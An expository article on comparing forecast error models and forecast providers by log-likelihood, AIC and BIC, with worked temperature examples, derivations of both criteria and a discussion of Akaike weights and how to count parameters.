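# Comparing forecast error models and forecast providers with AIC and BIC

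## Forecast errors, error models and likelihood

Statisticians use the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare models fitted to the same data. Each criterion combines the log-likelihood, which measures fit, with a penalty for the number of parameters. Forecasters use them to choose an error model for a series of forecasts, and some studies also use them to rank forecast providers.

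A forecast provider is any source that issues forecasts before the outcome is known, such as a weather service, a company, a panel of economists or a computer model. Many providers issue only point forecasts, which are single numbers. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the outcome is above the forecast. An error model is a probability distribution for these errors. Centring this distribution on a new point forecast gives a density forecast, which assigns a probability to every range of outcomes.

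Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, checked the main forecasting report of each G7 central bank and found no explicit measure of uncertainty in those of Canada, France and Germany. To provide one, they construct intervals around the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts of growth and inflation, using the absolute forecast errors from the previous eleven years. The sixth smallest error is the half-width of the 50% interval, and the ninth smallest is the half-width of the 80% interval.

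*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) likewise takes forecasts of GDP growth as given and models only their errors. Forecasters call this approach postprocessing. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1971 paper by Williams and Goodman.

An error model can also correct the forecast. In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* (2004), Jewson starts from a linear regression of observed temperature on the mean of an ensemble, a set of runs of one weather model. The regression shifts and rescales the forecast to remove bias, and the scatter around the fitted line gives the spread of the probabilistic forecast. Jewson notes that meteorologists had used such regressions since at least the early 1970s without always realising that they also produce a probabilistic forecast.

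### One forecast worked by hand

Suppose that a weather service forecasts 20 °C and the thermometer then shows 22 °C. The error e is +2. Suppose also that the error model is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The density forecast is a bell curve centred on 20 °C, and its height at 22 °C shows how much probability it placed near what happened. The natural logarithm of that height is

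log density = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ − e²/(2σ²)

The first term is a constant, about −0.92. The second falls as σ grows, because a wider curve spreads the same total probability more thinly. The third is a penalty for the forecast error, measured relative to σ. The table gives the result for three values of σ. Its last column uses five days of errors, as explained below.

| Standard deviation σ | Density at 22 °C | Log density at 22 °C | Log-likelihood over five days |
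|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.054 | −2.92 | −13.59 |
| 2 °C | 0.121 | −2.11 | −10.31 |
| 4 °C | 0.088 | −2.43 | −12.09 |

With σ at 1 °C, the forecast is overconfident, and the miss alone lowers the log-likelihood by 2. With σ at 4 °C, the miss lowers it by only 0.125, but the width of the curve lowers it by a further ln 4, or 1.39. Excess caution therefore also reduces the likelihood, though by less in this case.

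Overconfidence of this kind occurs in real forecasts. Jewson took a year of daily temperature forecasts for London Heathrow from the European weather centre ECMWF and used the ensemble spread directly as σ. These forecasts did significantly worse than the regression with a constant spread. At short lead times they did worse even than climatology, the long-run statistics for the season, because the raw ensemble spread understated the uncertainty.

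### From one day to a log-likelihood

One day provides little evidence, so forecasters add up the log densities over many days to get the log-likelihood. If the errors are independent, this sum equals the logarithm of the joint density of the whole series of outcomes under the model. For example, errors of +2, −1, +3, 0 and −2 °C over five days have squares that sum to 18, and the last column of the table shows the log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood is highest, at −10.30, when σ equals the root mean square of the errors, here 1.90 °C. This value is the maximum likelihood estimate of σ.

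The log score for a single outcome is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the value that occurred, which is the log-likelihood with the sign reversed. Minimising the total log score is therefore equivalent to maximising the likelihood, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Lower scores are better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. On the 22 °C day, the forecast with σ at 2 °C has a log score of 2.11 nats, and its mean log score over the five days is 2.06 nats.

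The log score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters achieve the best expected score only by stating the distribution they believe in. Meteorologists call it ignorance. Roulston and Smith (2002) derived it under that name in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*, from the amount of data compression that a forecast allows. They used base-2 logarithms, which express the score in bits and do not change any ranking.

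Log densities depend on the units of measurement. Measuring the temperatures in Fahrenheit would lower every figure in the table's third column by ln 1.8, about 0.59, but would not change the differences between rows. Only differences between models of the same outcomes, in the same units, are meaningful.

### Jewson's case for likelihood

Likelihood began as a tool for fitting distributions. The argument for judging forecasts by it comes from Jewson (2003), in *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*. Users of forecasts, he writes, need to know whether a forecast is adequately calibrated, whether it beats a simple alternative such as climatology, and which of several forecasts is best. He wants one measure for all of these purposes and proposes the likelihood, which he defines as the probability of the observations given the forecast. (For a continuous quantity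 such as temperature, that means the probability density.)

His central argument is that measuring how well a probabilistic forecast fits the observations is the same problem as measuring how well a distribution fits a set of samples. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed likelihood for that purpose in 1912.

Analysts can use the likelihood both to adjust a forecast and to assess it. They can apply it to temperature or rainfall, to yes-or-no events, and to many places and lead times at once. The likelihood can also account for correlation between errors through their covariance matrix.

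Jewson also connects likelihood with the most familiar measure of point forecasts, the root mean square error. When two normal density forecasts have the same constant σ, the terms without the errors cancel in the comparison, so the forecast with the higher likelihood is the one with the smaller root mean square error. (His printed log-likelihood omits the square on σ in the normalising term, which does not affect this argument.) If the spreads differ, the two measures can disagree, because likelihood also depends on the stated uncertainty.

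Jewson left open whether correlation between errors matters in practice. A forecast that is too warm on Monday is often too warm on Tuesday, and summing over the two days as if they were independent overrates such a forecast. He thought the ranking might still be the same.

A more basic objection is to how the log score treats extreme misses. The score depends only on the density at the outcome itself, so placing a lot of probability close by does not improve it. Waghmare and Ziegel call its penalties for very low densities harsh. They contrast it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards probability placed near the outcome and is the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology.

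Under the normal error model, the penalty for too small a σ can be harsh. When the error is zero, a forecast with σ at 1 °C has a log-likelihood 0.69 nats higher than one with σ at 2 °C. When the error is 8 °C, its log-likelihood is 23.3 nats lower, so one such day cancels the gains from 33 days with zero error.

Jewson considers this kind of severity a merit. In his example, an event has a true probability of 4%, one forecast gives it 10% and another gives it 0%. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, is better on average for the 0% forecast. Jewson thinks the 10% forecast is the right choice. The log score also ranks the 10% forecast higher, because the penalty is infinite if an event with a stated probability of zero occurs. He applies the same criticism of the Brier score to the CRPS.

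No theorem settles this dispute. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to suit the application. Comparing forecasts by AIC or BIC means choosing the log score.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the unknown truth

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected extra log score paid for using a given distribution in place of the true one. If g is the true density of the outcome Y and f is the density forecast, then

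D(g, f) = E[ln g(Y)] − E[ln f(Y)]

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from g. The divergence is zero when f equals g and positive otherwise. Suppose that the errors in the temperature example truly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Using a σ of 1 °C then costs 0.81 nats a day on average, and using 4 °C costs 0.32.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) relates the Kullback–Leibler divergence to betting. When a gambler bets optimally against a bookmaker, the difference between their log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's bank is multiplied. If the gambler's probabilities are correct, the expected value of that logarithm is the divergence of the bookmaker's probabilities from the gambler's.

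Nobody knows g for tomorrow's temperature, so nobody can compute D(g, f) directly. A comparison of two forecasts avoids the problem. Write the divergence for forecast A and subtract the divergence for forecast B. The term E[ln g(Y)] appears in both and cancels, which leaves

D(g, A) − D(g, B) = E[ln B(Y)] − E[ln A(Y)]

The truth now enters only as the source of the outcomes, so the observed outcomes can stand in for it. The average difference in log score over many days estimates the difference in divergence. It shows which forecast is closer to the truth and by how much, but not how far either is from the truth, so both may be poor.

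Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, applied this reasoning to daily returns on the S&P 500. They made forecasts for 1,700 days, re-estimating each model every day on the previous 1,703 days. Two of the models used the same GARCH equation, in which the variance moves with recent shocks, but different distributions around it. The mean log score was 1.6437 with a normal distribution and 1.6288 with a Student t distribution, which gives large moves more probability. The gap of 0.0149 nats a day adds up to about 25 nats over the 1,700 days.

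### Why fit flatters a model

Those 1,700 days were not used to estimate the parameters. Log-likelihoods are often calculated on the same data used for fitting, which makes them too favourable. In the five-day example, the estimate of 1.90 °C is by construction the value of σ that gives those five errors the highest log-likelihood, so even the true σ cannot give them a higher one. On new errors the true value does better on average, because the estimate partly reflects chance variation in one small sample.

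If forecast errors are independent and normal with a known mean of zero, and σ is estimated from n of them, the expected log score on a new error is exactly 1/(n − 2) nats worse than the expected mean log score on those n errors. The difference is a third of a nat with five errors and about a hundredth with a hundred.

Adding parameters generally widens the gap between how well an error model fits past data and how well it fits new data, so a flexible model can fit better than a simple one on past data but worse on new data. Jewson therefore compares likelihoods directly when the models have the same number of parameters and uses an information criterion when they don't. AIC and BIC account for the difference by penalizing additional parameters.

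A provider issued its past forecasts before the outcomes occurred, so their errors are genuine forecast errors. But an analyst who fits σ to those errors and computes the log-likelihood on the same errors is still evaluating the error model on the data used to fit it.

A recent result from Zaborowski and colleagues seems to point the other way. They built density forecasts for 14,407 monthly series, once from a forecasting model's residuals on its own fitting data and once from its errors on later data. The residuals gave better forecasts, judged by the CRPS, in 11 of 12 combinations of methods. However, the researchers had first rescaled the residuals to the larger spread expected of real forecast errors, and the other version used 72 fewer errors. They also scored every forecast on a final year kept out of the fitting. The finding supports using residuals to estimate the shape of an error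 distribution, but it does not weaken the case against scoring a model on the data used to fit it.

### Two questions to keep apart

People want density forecasts to be both calibrated and sharp. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, whatever the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. The log score depends on both properties but combines them into a single number, so calibration needs separate tests.

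Log-likelihood can be used for two different comparisons. In one, an analyst holds a single provider's point forecasts fixed and compares error models for them, such as a normal and a Student t distribution. Any difference in log-likelihood then comes from the error models.

In the other, the analyst asks which of two providers is better. The log-likelihood then depends on both the accuracy of each provider's point forecasts and the error model the analyst attached to them. Suppose that provider A has a root mean square error of 1.5 °C and provider B has one of 2 °C. If the analyst gives A a normal error model with σ at 0.5 °C and B one with σ at 2 °C, the mean log scores are 4.73 for A and 2.11 for B (lower is better), so A scores much worse even though its forecasts are more accurate. If the analyst keeps the same forecasts but sets A's σ to 1.5 °C, A's score falls to 1.82, which is better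 than B's.

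## What AIC and BIC each estimate

AIC and BIC both start from minus twice the maximised log-likelihood, and for both a lower value is better. They differ in what they charge for each fitted parameter:

AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2k

BIC = −2 log L̂ + k ln n

Here log L̂ is the maximised log-likelihood, k is the number of parameters fitted to the data and n is the number of observations (the next section explains how to count them). AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable the model is, given the data and some prior beliefs.

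### Where the AIC penalty comes from

Suppose an analyst fits an error model with k parameters to n independent forecast errors by maximum likelihood. The estimates are θ̂, and θ₀ denotes the parameter values that bring the model closest to the true distribution of the errors in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody knows θ₀, but it gives a fixed point of comparison.

The analyst wants to know what log-likelihood the fitted model would reach, on average, on n new errors. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, write this target as an average over both the past data that determine θ̂ and the new data. The maximised log-likelihood overestimates it, and the excess has two equal parts.

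One part arises on the past errors, which θ̂ fits better than θ₀ does by construction. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, and the gain over θ₀ is about Q/2, where

Q = n (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ₀)

and V is the average curvature of the log density per error. If the model is correct, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, whose mean is k. Fitting noise therefore adds k/2 to the log-likelihood on average.

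The other part comes from the new errors. On average, θ₀ fits them best, so using the estimate θ̂ instead loses about Q/2, which again averages k/2.

The expected log-likelihood of θ₀ itself is the same on past and new errors, because neither set played any part in choosing it. Adding the two parts gives

E[log L̂] − E[log-likelihood of θ̂ on n new errors] ≈ k/2 + k/2 = k

So log L̂ − k is an approximately unbiased estimate of the target. Akaike multiplied it by −2, for what Burnham and Anderson call "historical reasons", to get AIC. *Information criteria for model selection* (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023) gives the derivation in this form.

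Suppose a forecast has an unknown constant bias, and its errors are normal with a known σ of 2 °C. If an analyst estimates the bias as the mean of 100 errors, the standard error is 0.2 °C. An estimate that is 0.2 °C too high fits those 100 errors 0.5 nats better than the true bias does, but fits 100 new errors 0.5 nats worse on average. Averaged over all possible samples, the gain and the loss are each exactly 0.5 nats, and their total is 1, the number of parameters.

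AIC divided by 2n estimates the mean log score on new forecasts. In the five-day temperature example, the maximised log-likelihood is −10.30 with one parameter, σ. Subtracting 1 for that parameter gives −11.30, so the estimated log score is 2.26 nats per forecast instead of the uncorrected 2.06.

The correction removes a bias but doesn't reduce random variation. With 365 normal errors, the log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 13.5 nats across samples, which is much larger than a penalty of 1 or 2. Comparisons still work because two error models fitted to the same errors share most of that variation.

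### What the derivation assumes

The new data must come from the same process as the old. The observations must be independent, or the likelihood must describe their dependence. The likelihood must be smooth in the parameters, and n must be large compared with k, or the parabola will approximate the log-likelihood poorly. The last assumption is that the model is correct, or nearly so.

Akaike's original argument, in his 1973 paper *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, was not fully rigorous. In a commentary with the same title, de Leeuw (2011) calls the 1973 paper an "ideas paper" that gives expansions without precise conditions and mixes exact with asymptotic statements. Akaike worked with nested models and was interested in those that are "not too false", meaning that their distance from the truth is about as large as the sampling noise. De Leeuw adds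 that Akaike and his students later supplied rigorous versions.

Statisticians have since produced corrections for small samples and for wrong models.

**Small samples.** For linear regression with normal errors, the expected excess is exactly kn/(n − k − 1) rather than k. Building this into the criterion gives

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With one parameter and five errors, the excess is 5/3 nats, which matches the exact figure of 1/(n − 2) nats per error from the previous section. AIC subtracts only 1 nat. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless n is more than about 40 times the number of parameters in the largest model. They attribute many complaints that AIC overfits to a failure to use AICc.

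The difference between AIC and AICc matters for annual economic forecasts. Becker and colleagues, for example, built intervals from eleven yearly errors. With that sample size, if a normal model already has a constant bias and a spread, a slope that rescales the forecast must raise the log-likelihood by 1 to be worth adding under AIC, and by 1.96 under AICc. With 365 daily errors, the two criteria are nearly identical. AICc includes a correction because σ is estimated. In the bias example, where σ is known, the excess is exactly k at any sample size, so AICc would overcorrect. The AICc formula is only an approximation for a Student t or a skewed distribution.

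If the model is wrong, the average of Q is no longer k. In 1976 Takeuchi derived the general value, which is the trace of the matrix JV⁻¹. J measures how much the slope of the log density with respect to the parameters varies between observations. When the model is correct, J equals V and the trace is k. Takeuchi's criterion, TIC, uses twice the trace as its penalty.

For a normal error model with mean zero and an estimated σ, the trace is (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis (the mean fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance). Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3, so the trace is 1. Errors from a Student t distribution with six degrees of freedom have heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6, so the trace is 2.5, and AIC makes the wrong normal model look 1.5 nats better than it should. Over 365 days, though, the true t distribution fits better than the best normal by about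 11 nats on average, so this bias would seldom change the choice.

Few analysts use TIC. Burnham and Anderson point out that estimating the two matrices reliably takes quite large samples, and that the trace is often close to k anyway.

### The link with cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives almost the same result as AIC without a penalty. The analyst removes one error, fits the model to the rest, records the log density of the removed error under that model, and repeats this for every error. The sum is a log-likelihood in which each error is evaluated under a model fitted without it.

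Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, expanded this sum for large random samples as the maximised log-likelihood minus a trace of the same form as Takeuchi's. If the model is true, the trace equals the number of parameters, and choosing by leave-one-out cross-validation is equivalent to choosing by AIC. De Leeuw considers this by far the most natural justification of AIC.

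AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation can differ in small samples. For the five temperature errors, the leave-one-out sum is −10.99, compared with −11.30 from AIC and −11.96 from AICc. None of the five errors is extreme, so removing any one changes the estimate of σ only moderately, and cross-validation shows less overfitting than the theory predicts for a typical normal sample. Five errors are too few to show which figure is closest to the truth.

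### How Schwarz derived BIC

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, instead considered an analyst who gives each of several models a prior probability and gives the parameters within each model a prior distribution. If the penalty for choosing a wrong model is fixed, the best decision is to choose the model with the highest probability given the data.

That probability depends on the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior π(θ):

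p(data | model) = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ

AIC starts from the maximum likelihood. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all of a model's parameter values, including those that fit badly. In a model with many parameters, each region of parameter space that the data rule out lowers that average, so no separate penalty for the number of parameters is necessary.

The integral is usually hard to compute, but with many observations the likelihood has a narrow peak at θ̂. Laplace's method replaces the log-likelihood near the peak with a parabola and treats the prior as constant across it. The integral becomes a Gaussian one with a known answer:

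log p(data | model) ≈ log L̂ + ln π(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det(nV)

The matrix nV has k rows, so its determinant is nᵏ times that of V, and the last term splits into −(k/2) ln n and −½ ln det V. Collecting terms gives

log p(data | model) ≈ log L̂ − (k/2) ln n + [ln π(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det V]

Schwarz kept the terms that grow with n and dropped the bracket, which stays bounded. Multiplying by −2 gives BIC.

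The ln n term arises because the peak narrows in proportion to 1/√n along each parameter, while the prior keeps its width. The share of the prior that lies under the peak therefore shrinks by a factor of √n for each parameter, and the logarithm of that factor is ½ ln n.

Schwarz proved the result for independent, identically distributed observations from an exponential family (a class that includes the normal distribution). The competing models were linear subspaces of one parameter space. He allowed almost any prior, provided its density was bounded and did not fall to zero. He concluded that the leading terms are valid beyond the Bayesian setting, because they do not depend on the prior.

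Coding theory supports him on that point. Suppose someone wants to transmit the data in as few bits as possible, using a model that must also be transmitted. Stating each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n takes about ½ log₂ n bits. Zhang and colleagues explain that minimising the total length of the message leads to BIC without using a prior.

### What BIC leaves out

The dropped bracket contains the prior density at the estimates and the curvature per observation. Schwarz's approximation also omits the model's prior probability. As n grows, these terms become negligible relative to log L̂ but do not shrink, and they can decide a close comparison.

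The integral can be computed exactly in the bias example, which shows how large the effect is. The example compares a model without bias with one that estimates it, using 365 errors with σ known to be 2 °C and a normal prior for the bias centred on zero. An analyst who expects biases of about 0.5 °C, and so uses that as the prior standard deviation, should include the parameter if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 1.65. This threshold rises to 2.96 for a prior standard deviation of 2 °C and 4.56 for 10 °C. BIC's threshold is 2.95 regardless of the analyst's prior. That corresponds to a prior about as wide as the distribution of a single error, which is very wide for the bias of a weather service that corrects its forecasts.

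The odds on the two models change by a factor of about 18 between the narrowest and the widest of these priors. More data would not reduce this factor, which settles near 20 in large samples. BIC is therefore a rough guide to the probability of a model, and it is roughest when the two models are close.

### What an extra parameter has to earn

AIC favours adding a parameter to a model only if it raises the maximised log-likelihood by more than 1. BIC requires an increase of more than ½ ln n, which is 2.95 for a year of daily errors. As Schwarz noted, BIC is the stricter of the two when there are 8 or more observations.

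A useless parameter also raises the log-likelihood, because it fits some noise. For nested models in large samples, twice the gain follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The probability that it exceeds 2 is 16%, so AIC admits a useless parameter about one time in six, however much data there is. For BIC the probability falls as n grows:

| Number of errors (n) | Gain needed under BIC | Chance that BIC admits a useless parameter |
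|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.20 | 12% |
| 50 | 1.96 | 4.8% |
| 365 | 2.95 | 1.5% |
| 3,650 | 4.10 | 0.4% |

Choosing between two nested models by AIC or BIC amounts to a significance test. If the models differ by one parameter, AIC tests it at the 16% level. BIC's level falls as the sample grows and is close to the conventional 5% with 50 errors.

These rates assume that the useless parameter could move in either direction from its true value. Choosing between a normal and a Student t distribution breaks this assumption, because the normal is the limiting case of the t and the t's tails can only be heavier. If the errors are normal, the rates are about half as large in big samples.

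They also apply to one parameter at a time. With four independent useless parameters to choose from, selection by AIC includes at least one about half the time, and selection by BIC about 6% of the time at n = 365. *The LMSz method*, a study of growth charts for children with rare genetic disorders, ran a check of this kind on random normal data. AIC picked the correct model, with no effects, in 53% of cases, and BIC in 97%. Needless parameters can make a model a worse explanation of the data while barely changing its predictions. On the study's real data, the AIC models had 74 coefficients and the BIC models 53, but the fitted curves were not materially different, probably because the extra coefficients were small.

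When the list of candidates is very long, the AIC and BIC penalties are both too small. Gerardos (2025), in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, therefore makes the penalty for each parameter depend on how many candidate parameters the search began with. On simulated systems, his criterion was better than AIC, BIC and cross-validation at both identifying the exact model and predicting. Burnham and Anderson prefer to avoid the problem by choosing a short list of candidates on scientific grounds.

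### Consistency and efficiency

Statisticians judge selection rules by their consistency and efficiency. A rule is consistent if its probability of choosing the true model approaches one as n grows, provided that model is on the list. If several listed models contain the truth, the one with the fewest parameters counts as the true model. A rule is efficient if the prediction loss of the chosen model approaches the smallest loss that any model on the list achieves.

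BIC is consistent. Its penalty for each parameter grows like ln n, while the gain in fit from a parameter that belongs in the model grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds the penalty. The gain from a useless parameter does not grow, so BIC eventually excludes it. AIC is not consistent because its penalty for each parameter is fixed, so it keeps including useless parameters at the same rate as n grows.

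Whether AIC or BIC is efficient depends on whether any candidate model is correct. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a parametric scenario, in which at least one candidate is correct, from a nonparametric one, in which none is correct but larger models come ever closer to the truth. In the nonparametric scenario, AIC is efficient and BIC is not. In the parametric scenario, BIC is efficient and AIC is not if more than one candidate is correct, because AIC keeps including unnecessary parameters.

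BIC's stricter penalty can make predictions worse by leaving out a small but real bias. Suppose the bias is 0.2 °C, σ is known to be 2 °C, and the analyst has 365 past errors. Compared with knowing the true bias, ignoring it lowers the expected log-likelihood of the next 365 forecast errors by 1.8 nats, while estimating it lowers it by 0.5 nats on average, so the analyst should include it. AIC includes the bias in 69% of samples and BIC in 30%. If there is no bias, AIC wrongly includes one in 16% of samples and BIC in 1.5%. The effect on predictions is small either way, since 1.8 nats over 365 forecasts is 0.005 nats per forecast.

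Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no rule can combine BIC's consistency with AIC's minimax-rate optimality in estimating a regression function. A rule is minimax-rate optimal, a stricter standard than efficiency, if its worst-case loss over all the truths that might hold shrinks as fast as that of the best possible method. Yang also showed that averaging the models with Bayesian weights cannot achieve both properties.

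The bias example shows why. BIC will include any fixed bias once there are enough errors, but at every sample size some bias sits right at the hurdle. With 365 errors, that bias is 0.25 °C. BIC omits it about half the time, and each omission loses 2.95 nats over the next 365 forecasts. With 3,650 errors, the bias at the hurdle is smaller, but omitting it loses 4.10 nats over the next 3,650 forecasts, while estimating it still loses half a nat. A consistent rule needs a hurdle that rises without limit, so its worst-case loss also grows without limit relative to the best attainable.

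Efficiency is easier to achieve because its definition holds the truth fixed as n grows. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) describes an index, computed from the data, that analysts can use to judge which of the two scenarios is more plausible. They can then choose AIC or BIC accordingly and be efficient in both scenarios. Zhang and colleagues describe another solution, the bridge criterion, which Ding helped to devise. Its penalty rises steeply for small models and more gently for large ones. Neither method contradicts Yang's theorem, since both can still do badly when a real effect is near the limit of what the data can detect.

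### The case for AIC

Burnham and Anderson defend AIC on the grounds that no model of real data is true. They argue that reality contains a few large effects and many progressively smaller ones, and that a larger sample reveals more of them, so the right size of model depends on the sample size, n. AIC is meant to select the model that will predict best once its parameters have been estimated from the available sample. With unlimited data, BIC may select a model far too large to estimate well from a year of forecast errors, and with only that year of errors it may select one that is too small.

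They tested this with simulations based on measurements of body fat in 252 men. They built 13 models to generate data. The first included only the largest effect, and each later model added the next largest, until the last included all 13. They drew 10,000 samples from each model, fitted all 8,192 possible regressions to every sample, chose one by AICc and one by BIC, and measured how well each predicted. With one effect, the squared prediction error under AICc was 2.53 times that under BIC. With four effects, the errors were equal. With all 13, the error was 26% lower under AICc than under BIC.

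The sizes of the effects explain much of this pattern. With 252 observations, AIC tends to include effects more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and BIC those more than about 2.4. Seven of the 13 effects lie between those limits. Real data with a different mix of effects would give a different result. The simulation therefore shows when AIC predicts better, but the claim that most real data are of that kind rests on Burnham and Anderson's judgement.

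*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* presents pairs of regression models in which the model with more parameters predicts better, but the two likelihoods stay close however large the sample. BIC, like every other criterion whose penalty per parameter grows without limit, almost certainly chooses the smaller model once the sample is large enough. These examples do not depend on tapering effects.

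The case for AIC is strong when an analyst wants an error model for issuing density forecasts, because AIC estimates the expected log score on new forecasts, which the analyst wants to minimise.

### The case for BIC

Sometimes an analyst wants to learn how the errors behave, such as whether a provider has a bias at all or whether its errors are larger in winter. A rule that gives a false positive for bias one time in six, even after a century of data, is poorly suited to this. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that switching between models that perform alike does little harm when the purpose is prediction, but an explanation that changes with every new batch of data is not very useful.

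Schwarz wrote that AIC cannot be asymptotically optimal under his assumptions, and that he knew of no published proof that it was. Later work proved that AIC is asymptotically optimal under the other set of assumptions, in which no candidate model is true.

With enough data, BIC selects what Burnham and Anderson call the quasi-true model, which is the one with the fewest parameters among the models that come closest to the truth. Burnham and Anderson generally prefer AIC, but they reject the common objection that BIC requires a true model on the list. The quasi-true model may still describe reality poorly, and a BIC-based probability close to one does not make it true.

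In an early application of AIC, Akaike reanalysed a time series that Peter Whittle had modelled using the four most recent values. Whittle had chosen that number with likelihood-ratio tests, whereas AIC selected 65. According to de Leeuw, Akaike took this as a warning against testing one step at a time, but a defender of BIC could take it as a warning against AIC. Nobody knows the true order of the series, so the example cannot show which interpretation is right.

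### Akaike weights and model probabilities

Both criteria can spread support over the whole list of models instead of choosing one. Let Δᵢ be the AIC of model i minus the lowest AIC on the list. The Akaike weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

so the weights sum to one. Using BIC differences in the same formula gives approximate posterior probabilities, on the assumption that all the models were equally probable beforehand.

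Akaike weights and BIC probabilities can be highest for different models on the same data. Suppose that adding a bias parameter to an error model raises the log-likelihood by 2 nats over 365 days. AIC falls by 2, and the model with the bias gets an Akaike weight of 73%. BIC rises by 1.9, and the model without the bias gets a probability of 72%.

The Akaike and BIC weights don't contradict each other, because they are probabilities of different things. Burnham and Anderson interpret an Akaike weight as the probability that a model is the best on the list in the Kullback–Leibler sense, given that its parameters must be estimated from a sample of this size. They concede that within information theory alone this interpretation is only heuristic. The BIC weight is the probability that a model is the quasi-true one. Both are conditional on the data and on the list. Adding another candidate changes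 every weight, though not the ratio between two existing ones, and the weights sum to one even if every model on the list is bad.

Both also depend on a prior over the models. Burnham and Anderson show that Akaike weights are Bayesian probabilities, for large samples, if the prior probability of each model is proportional to

exp(½ k ln n − k)

With 365 errors, this prior favours a model with one extra parameter by 7 to 1, and a model with ten extra parameters by about 300 million to 1. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that in some cases the implied prior gives almost no weight to any but the largest models. It recommends BIC weights with prior probabilities that the analyst states openly.

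Burnham and Anderson defend the prior as "savvy". They argue that it should depend on both the sample size n and the number of parameters k, because more data support estimating more parameters, and that equal probabilities are "never innocent" either. This is reasonable if the prior describes which model will be most useful at a given sample size. It makes little sense as a belief about which model is true, since the truth does not change when more errors arrive. An Akaike weight of 73% for the model with a bias therefore supports using that model for the next forecasts, but it does not mean there is a 73% probability that the bias exists.

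Burnham and Anderson also offer rules of thumb for AIC differences. A model within 2 of the best has substantial support, one that is 4 to 7 behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. The scale measures the strength of evidence, not the size of the advantage. A difference of 10 is 5 nats in total whatever the sample size, so over 365 forecasts it averages 0.014 nats per forecast.

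## Which parameters and observations to count

Akaike defined the AIC penalty as 2k, where k is the number of "independently adjusted parameters within the model". The penalty corrects for fitting and scoring a model on the same outcomes, so k includes only parameters that were adjusted to those outcomes.

When a constraint links parameters, only those estimated independently count. An analyst who estimates an overall bias and twelve monthly deviations that sum to zero has fitted 12 parameters, not 13.

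### What k covers

Suppose a weather service issues a forecast every day for a year, and an analyst then fits a bias and a spread σ to the 365 errors. The count is k = 2, whether the service runs a physical simulator or a neural network with 30 million weights. The weights were set before the first outcome, so they could not fit the noise in that year's outcomes. If the network overfitted its training data, its forecasts are worse, which already lowers the log-likelihood. Counting the weights would add 60 million to the AIC, while the log-likelihood for a year of daily errors with a σ of 2 °C is only about −771.

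Analysts can seldom count a provider's parameters, because the forecasts may rest on judgement or on procedures that outsiders never see. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* points out that a model of past errors requires no knowledge of how the provider made its forecasts. *Quantifying Uncertainty with a Derivative Tracking SDE Model* (2020), for example, fits error models to wind power forecasts from three providers in Uruguay without modelling how any of the providers works.

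A parameter counts toward k only if it was fitted to the data being scored. A σ estimated from last year's errors adds nothing to k when the analyst scores this year's forecasts. If the provider issues its own density forecasts and the analyst fits nothing, k is zero, and AIC and BIC both equal minus twice the log-likelihood.

The count also assumes a maximum likelihood fit, as the Hyndsight blog post *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* stresses. An analyst who sets σ from the median absolute error has still fitted it to the outcomes, but the usual penalty no longer measures the resulting bias exactly.

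### Hard cases for the rule

Weather centres often recompute forecasts for past dates with a new model. The model's parameters also count toward k if the provider tuned them on the scored outcomes, but not if it fixed them all using only earlier data.

The effect can be large. Suppose a provider fits 20 regression coefficients by least squares to the same 365 outcomes that the analyst later scores. Including σ, there are 21 fitted parameters, and the small-sample formula kn/(n − k − 1) gives an expected excess of 22 nats. An analyst who counts only σ subtracts 1 nat, so the provider's AIC is about 43 too low.

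No simple parameter count works for a neural network retrained on the scored outcomes. Training methods usually keep the weights from fitting the data as closely as they could, so counting every weight makes the penalty far too large, and counting none makes it too small. The analyst should score the network only on outcomes it was not trained on.

Recomputed forecasts can have another advantage that changing k cannot correct. Statistical offices revise GDP figures for years after publication, so a model rerun today on the revised data uses information that no forecaster had at the time.

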